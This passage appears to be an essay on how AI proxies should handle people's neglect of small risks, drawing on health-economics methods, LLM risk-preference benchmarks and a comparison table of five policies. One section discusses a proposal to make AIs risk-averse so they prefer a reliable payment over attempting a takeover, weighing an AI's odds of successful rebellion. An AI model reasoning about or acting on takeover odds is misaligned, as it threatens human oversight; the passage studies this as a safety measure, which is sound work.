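Copying the person's neglect is the natural policy for a system that acts as their proxy. It requires records of many choices like the ones the system will face, preferably including the options the person rejected. It works for Kate because she knows the odds and dislikes gambling on her dinner. But copying fails when someone refuses a precaution because they have never heard of the accident it prevents. They have no attitude to that risk for a proxy to represent, and a good human representative would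 tell them about it.

### Correcting the values

Health economists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers. To decide whether a treatment is worth its risks, they need to rate life with a condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In the *standard gamble*, they ask a patient the highest risk of death they would accept in an operation that otherwise cures the condition. If the answer is 10%, life with the condition has a value of 0.90 under expected utility theory, because the patient considers it as good as a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death.

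Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, of expected utility, argue that this calculation gives the wrong value when people distort probabilities. They propose using prospect theory to infer the values and expected utility to choose the treatment. For the standard gamble, the corrected value is

w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

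Here p is the chance of a cure at which the patient is indifferent, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the 90% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.71, the 10% chance of death has a weight of 0.17, and λ is 2.25. The value of living with the condition is then 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65.

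This correction is so drastic that a doctor who relied on it could recommend an operation with a 30% risk of death to a patient who had refused to accept more than 10%. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using corrected values only when it isn't possible to work through the biases with the person in an interactive session.

Some evidence suggests that the correction removes a real distortion. Different ways of measuring the value of a condition should agree, but without correction they usually don't. In the 2001 experiment, the correction eliminated the discrepancy between two methods. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, repeated the test with 99 students, who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. In sessions of about 55 minutes, they measured each student's own weighting curve and aversion to losses instead of using median estimates. Two methods gave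 significantly different values for three conditions before the correction, but not after it. This agreement doesn't prove that the corrected values are right, and Lipman and colleagues call for further validation.

To correct for neglect, a developer needs to know that the person neglects small chances, and can't learn this from the median curves. If the system used those curves to interpret the refused precaution, the accident would seem even less important. The system therefore needs choices about larger chances of the same accident, or other evidence of how bad it would be.

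### Consulting the person about their attitudes

An assistant could show the user that their choices about large and small chances of the same accident conflict, and ask whether they want to keep both. This resembles the interactive sessions that Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer, except that the user may keep an attitude that violates expected utility.

To do this, the system first needs an estimate of the person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence and advise against inferring it from hypothetical choices between lotteries. People are more cautious with real money, especially when the stakes are high, and different methods identify different people as the most cautious. Self-reports are better evidence. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's answers to a question about how willing they were to take risks predicted their behaviour in experiments with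 real payoffs. Records of past behaviour, such as trades in an investment app, are also good evidence for decisions of the same kind.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a system start by asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assign them to one of five profiles. People with the most cautious profile would arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and people with the boldest would arrive one hour before. The system can adjust the profile as it learns more, but it shouldn't assume that someone who is bold with investments is also bold with their health.

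Asking people to rate their own attitude to risk works less well for tiny probabilities. Someone who never insures against floods but is terrified of flying might rate themselves 5 out of 10, which would hide both the neglect and the exaggeration. Past behaviour isn't much better, because it doesn't show whether the person noticed the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention people who ignore very unlikely outcomes, but concentrate on those who especially want to avoid bad outcomes.

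A general rating is the most reliable evidence of someone's attitude to risk, but it is too coarse to separate the weight they give a rare accident from how bad they think it is. Separating the two requires choices in which the probability and the outcome vary independently, which experimenters usually get from lotteries. A system could use the general rating as a default and ask specific questions only about the few rare risks that matter most.

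In another example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings on something very risky, and the bet pays off. You have lost something only if you care about avoiding such risks as well as about the money. A system could similarly ask whether the person would mind if it had quietly bought the precaution for them. Someone who would be pleased, or wouldn't care, probably isn't attached to ignoring small risks, so the system can safely correct for the neglect.

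Consulting people takes time, and they may leave a conflict unresolved, as they often did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The system then has to use another policy.

### Asking differently

A system can avoid probability weighting by asking about outcomes without mentioning any risk. Health economists do this with the *time trade-off*, in which people judge how many years in full health would be as good as, say, 20 years with a condition. If someone answers 15, a year with the condition is worth 15/20, or 0.75, of a year in full health. Loss aversion and a tendency to care less about distant years can still distort the answer. For the precaution, a system could ask whether the person would rather have the accident or lose their savings, and then multiply by the probabilities itself.

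When a question has to involve risk, it helps to make both options risky. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) had people compare a 35% chance of living with a health condition with some chance of full health, where the alternative in both gambles was death. If a person finds a 28% chance of full health equally good, the value of the condition is 0.28/0.35, or 0.80. Expected utility gave consistent values for these questions but not for ones that compared a risk with a sure outcome. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people may distort probabilities in the 10% to 20% range less than researchers had thought. By this standard, asking someone to pay a sure 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk is a poor way to learn what they value.

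The system could also present the risk differently, for example as a frequency. "In a city of a million people, 100 will have this accident" means the same as a probability of 1 in 10,000 and may be harder to dismiss. But it also draws attention to the victims, which could make the person exaggerate the risk instead of ignoring it.

Another option is to describe the risk over a longer period. In Sunstein's seat belt example, most people dismissed a 0.00000025 chance of dying in a car accident on each trip. Over 40,000 trips, or two trips a day for 55 years, that chance becomes about 1%. This is a fair description of a risk that someone takes every day, but it doesn't help with a risk they will face only once.

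Simulated experience is harder to get right. A short simulation would usually contain no accidents, so it would probably encourage the neglect. At odds of 1 in 10,000 per trip, a person would have to watch 100,000 trips to see ten accidents on average. A program could show only the total number of accidents, but then the person would be reading a description again.

These methods improve the evidence, but none determines what the system should do with it. They also give the designer influence over the answer. If a person ignores the risk when they read a percentage but pays when they read about 100 victims, the designer still has to decide which response to act on.

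### Limiting severe harms by rule

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several arrangements between complete deference to users and a single attitude to risk fixed by the developer. In one, the system adopts its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable, so a self-driving car shouldn't copy someone who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. In another, users choose from a menu after experts have removed the most extreme options, as investment firms do with portfolios. Overall, they favour the off-the-shelf approach, partly because a developer that lets users choose reckless agents may share the blame for what those agents do.

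A rule against severe harms doesn't have to be learned from people's choices, but it does require estimates of how likely the harms are. A ban on any chance of serious injury would stop a system from recommending a car journey, so the developer must choose a maximum probability. If that maximum applies to each decision separately, small risks can still add up to a great deal of harm over many decisions. A better rule might limit the expected number of serious injuries per year across all users.

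Language models may respond more consistently to explicit limits than to vague concerns. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) looked at scenarios in which models chose cautiously. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the choices when a poor result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, but changed them much more when a poor result only meant less revenue or fewer trips. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only three cases of each kind.

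Rules don't cover harms that nobody foresaw, and they don help a system choose among the options they permit. For example, a rule that allows both buying and refusing the precaution doesn't settle whether the system should neglect the tiny probability.

### Giving a language model an attitude to risk

Several of these policies assume that a developer can make a model adopt a particular attitude to risk. Many models keep the same attitude whether they are choosing for themselves or for a human. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50:50 gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as equivalent to about 9.6 sure tokens when choosing for itself, but only 7.8 when choosing for a human. Four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, didn't distinguish between the two cases and made choices close to expected value in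 both.

Training can change a model's attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues used preferred and rejected answers to train small open models to follow a chosen utility function, and the models matched its choices 85–98% of the time. The training changed their attitudes to money much more than their attitudes to health or safety, probably because the examples came from financial lotteries. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to adopt the risk attitudes of different kinds of people. The models did reasonably well in simple situations but worse in complex ones, and preference training helped with the parameters that describe attitudes to losses.

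These results don't show that a developer could set the weight a model gives to a 1-in-10,000 chance. Wang and colleagues trained models on different ways of valuing outcomes, but even their version of prospect theory left the probabilities undistorted. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only 50:50 gambles, and they recommend further work on very small chances of extreme outcomes. They also found that the leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. A test with small, ordinary gambles may therefore not predict how a model treats a small chance of catastrophe.

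### AI systems that are cautious with their own resources

A developer can also choose an AI's attitude to risk for safety reasons, without trying to match anyone's. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. An AI trained this way would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to take over, even if it had goals its developers didn't intend.

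The proposal recommends approximating this utility function, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Each extra dollar adds less value for the AI than the one before, and the total value can never exceed 1. Suppose the AI assigns a 50% chance to winning the universe by rebelling, and a 51% chance to receiving a payment for cooperating, which people might not honour. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5 to the AI, so a payment of 394 dollars makes cooperating worth slightly more. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. The method fails if the AI is so powerful that it considers a rebellion more likely to succeed than the payment is to be made. Too much risk aversion would also backfire, because the AI would choose to steal a small sum at almost no risk over waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

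Researchers have begun to test whether such training works. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be risk-averse when little was at stake, then gave it choices with astronomical stakes. The most successful training raised the share of choices in which it took the safe, cooperative option from 2% to about 70%, which they conclude isn't yet consistent enough for a safeguard. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution describing a risk-averse character and trained four models on it. These models did about as well as models trained directly on the test's format, and two of them did better in unfamiliar situations.

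The utility function's upper limit keeps vast rewards from dominating the AI's decisions without making it ignore small probabilities. This AI would pay at most a hundred-millionth of a cent for a one-in-a-trillion chance of unlimited wealth.

But the function has no lower limit, so it would be a terrible way to handle a user's losses. An AI that followed it exactly would pay up to 69 dollars to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 2,763 dollars. A developer who adopted the proposal would therefore need to separate the AI's attitude to its own resources from how it weighs its user's risks.

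### Four test cases

As before, suppose the accident would be as bad for the person as losing 5 million dollars. The lottery ticket costs 2 dollars and has a 1-in-a-million chance of winning 1 million dollars. The stranger asks for 5 dollars. The fault causes an accident as serious as the person's, and the system repeats the faulty decision ten million times a day.

| Policy | Ignored 1-in-10,000 accident | Lottery ticket the buyer enjoys | Vast reward at odds of one in a trillion | One-in-a-million fault, ten million times a day |
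|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Refuses the precaution | Buys the ticket | Refuses, as most people would | Leaves the fault in place |
| Correcting | Buys the precaution | Refuses, unless it counts the enjoyment | Pays, if the reward is large enough | Fixes the fault |
| Consulting | Does what the person endorses | Buys, if they stand by the choice | Refuses, if they stand by ignoring such odds | Can't settle it if others are at risk |
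| Asking differently | May persuade the person to pay | Can reveal whether they want the fun or the money | Little help | Makes the ten accidents a day obvious |
| Limiting | Buys, if the rule covers the accident | Leaves it to the buyer | Refuses only if a rule limits such payments | Fixes it, if the limit applies to the total |

For the precaution, correcting the neglect gives the right answer unless the person has deliberately decided to ignore such risks. The system can find out whether they have by consulting them. Copying the neglect gives the wrong answer for everyone who never noticed the risk.

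The lottery ticket is worth 1 dollar on average, so a system that considers only the money will refuse to buy it. But the buyer may get more than a dollar's worth of pleasure from a week of imagining what they would do with the prize. That pleasure is also an outcome, and a system that leaves it out misjudges what the person values. To check whether the person values the anticipation, the system could offer an instant ticket with the same odds. Someone who enjoys the anticipation should prefer to wait for the draw.

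Correcting the neglect leads to fanaticism in the case of the stranger's promise. If every dollar is worth the same, a system that maximises expected utility will hand over the 5 dollars once he promises more than 5 trillion. Diminishing returns barely help, because on Tversky and Kahneman's value curve for gains, he only has to raise the promise to about 220 trillion. Dismissing such odds protects people from this trick, and a system that removes all their neglect also removes that protection.

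Copying is safe here only if the system copies what people actually do. A system that instead extended Prelec's curve far beyond the range anyone has tested would give a one-in-a-trillion chance a weight of about 0.00018, so it would pay the stranger for a promise of about 28,000 dollars.

A developer could correct for people's neglect of tiny probabilities but have the system ignore chances below one in a billion. The system would then reject the stranger but still count both the accident and the fault. Monton's cut-off is too low to reject the stranger. The one-in-a-billion cut-off has the drawbacks of any threshold, and it has to apply to the system's decisions as a whole rather than to each one. A fault with a 1-in-10-billion chance of causing an accident per decision falls below the cut-off, but at ten million decisions a day it would still cause an accident about every 1,000 days. An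 upper limit on value would also make the system reject the stranger, but such limits are hard to defend when the reward is other people's lives.

For the one-in-a-million fault, correcting the neglect works even if the system considers each decision separately. The expected loss is 5 dollars per decision, or 50 million dollars a day, so the system fixes the fault if the fix costs less than 5 dollars per decision. Consulting users isn't enough, because they can accept the risk for themselves but not for a pedestrian. A limit of one accident a year across all users would rule out the fault, but a limit of one in 100,000 on each decision would allow it and its ten accidents a day.
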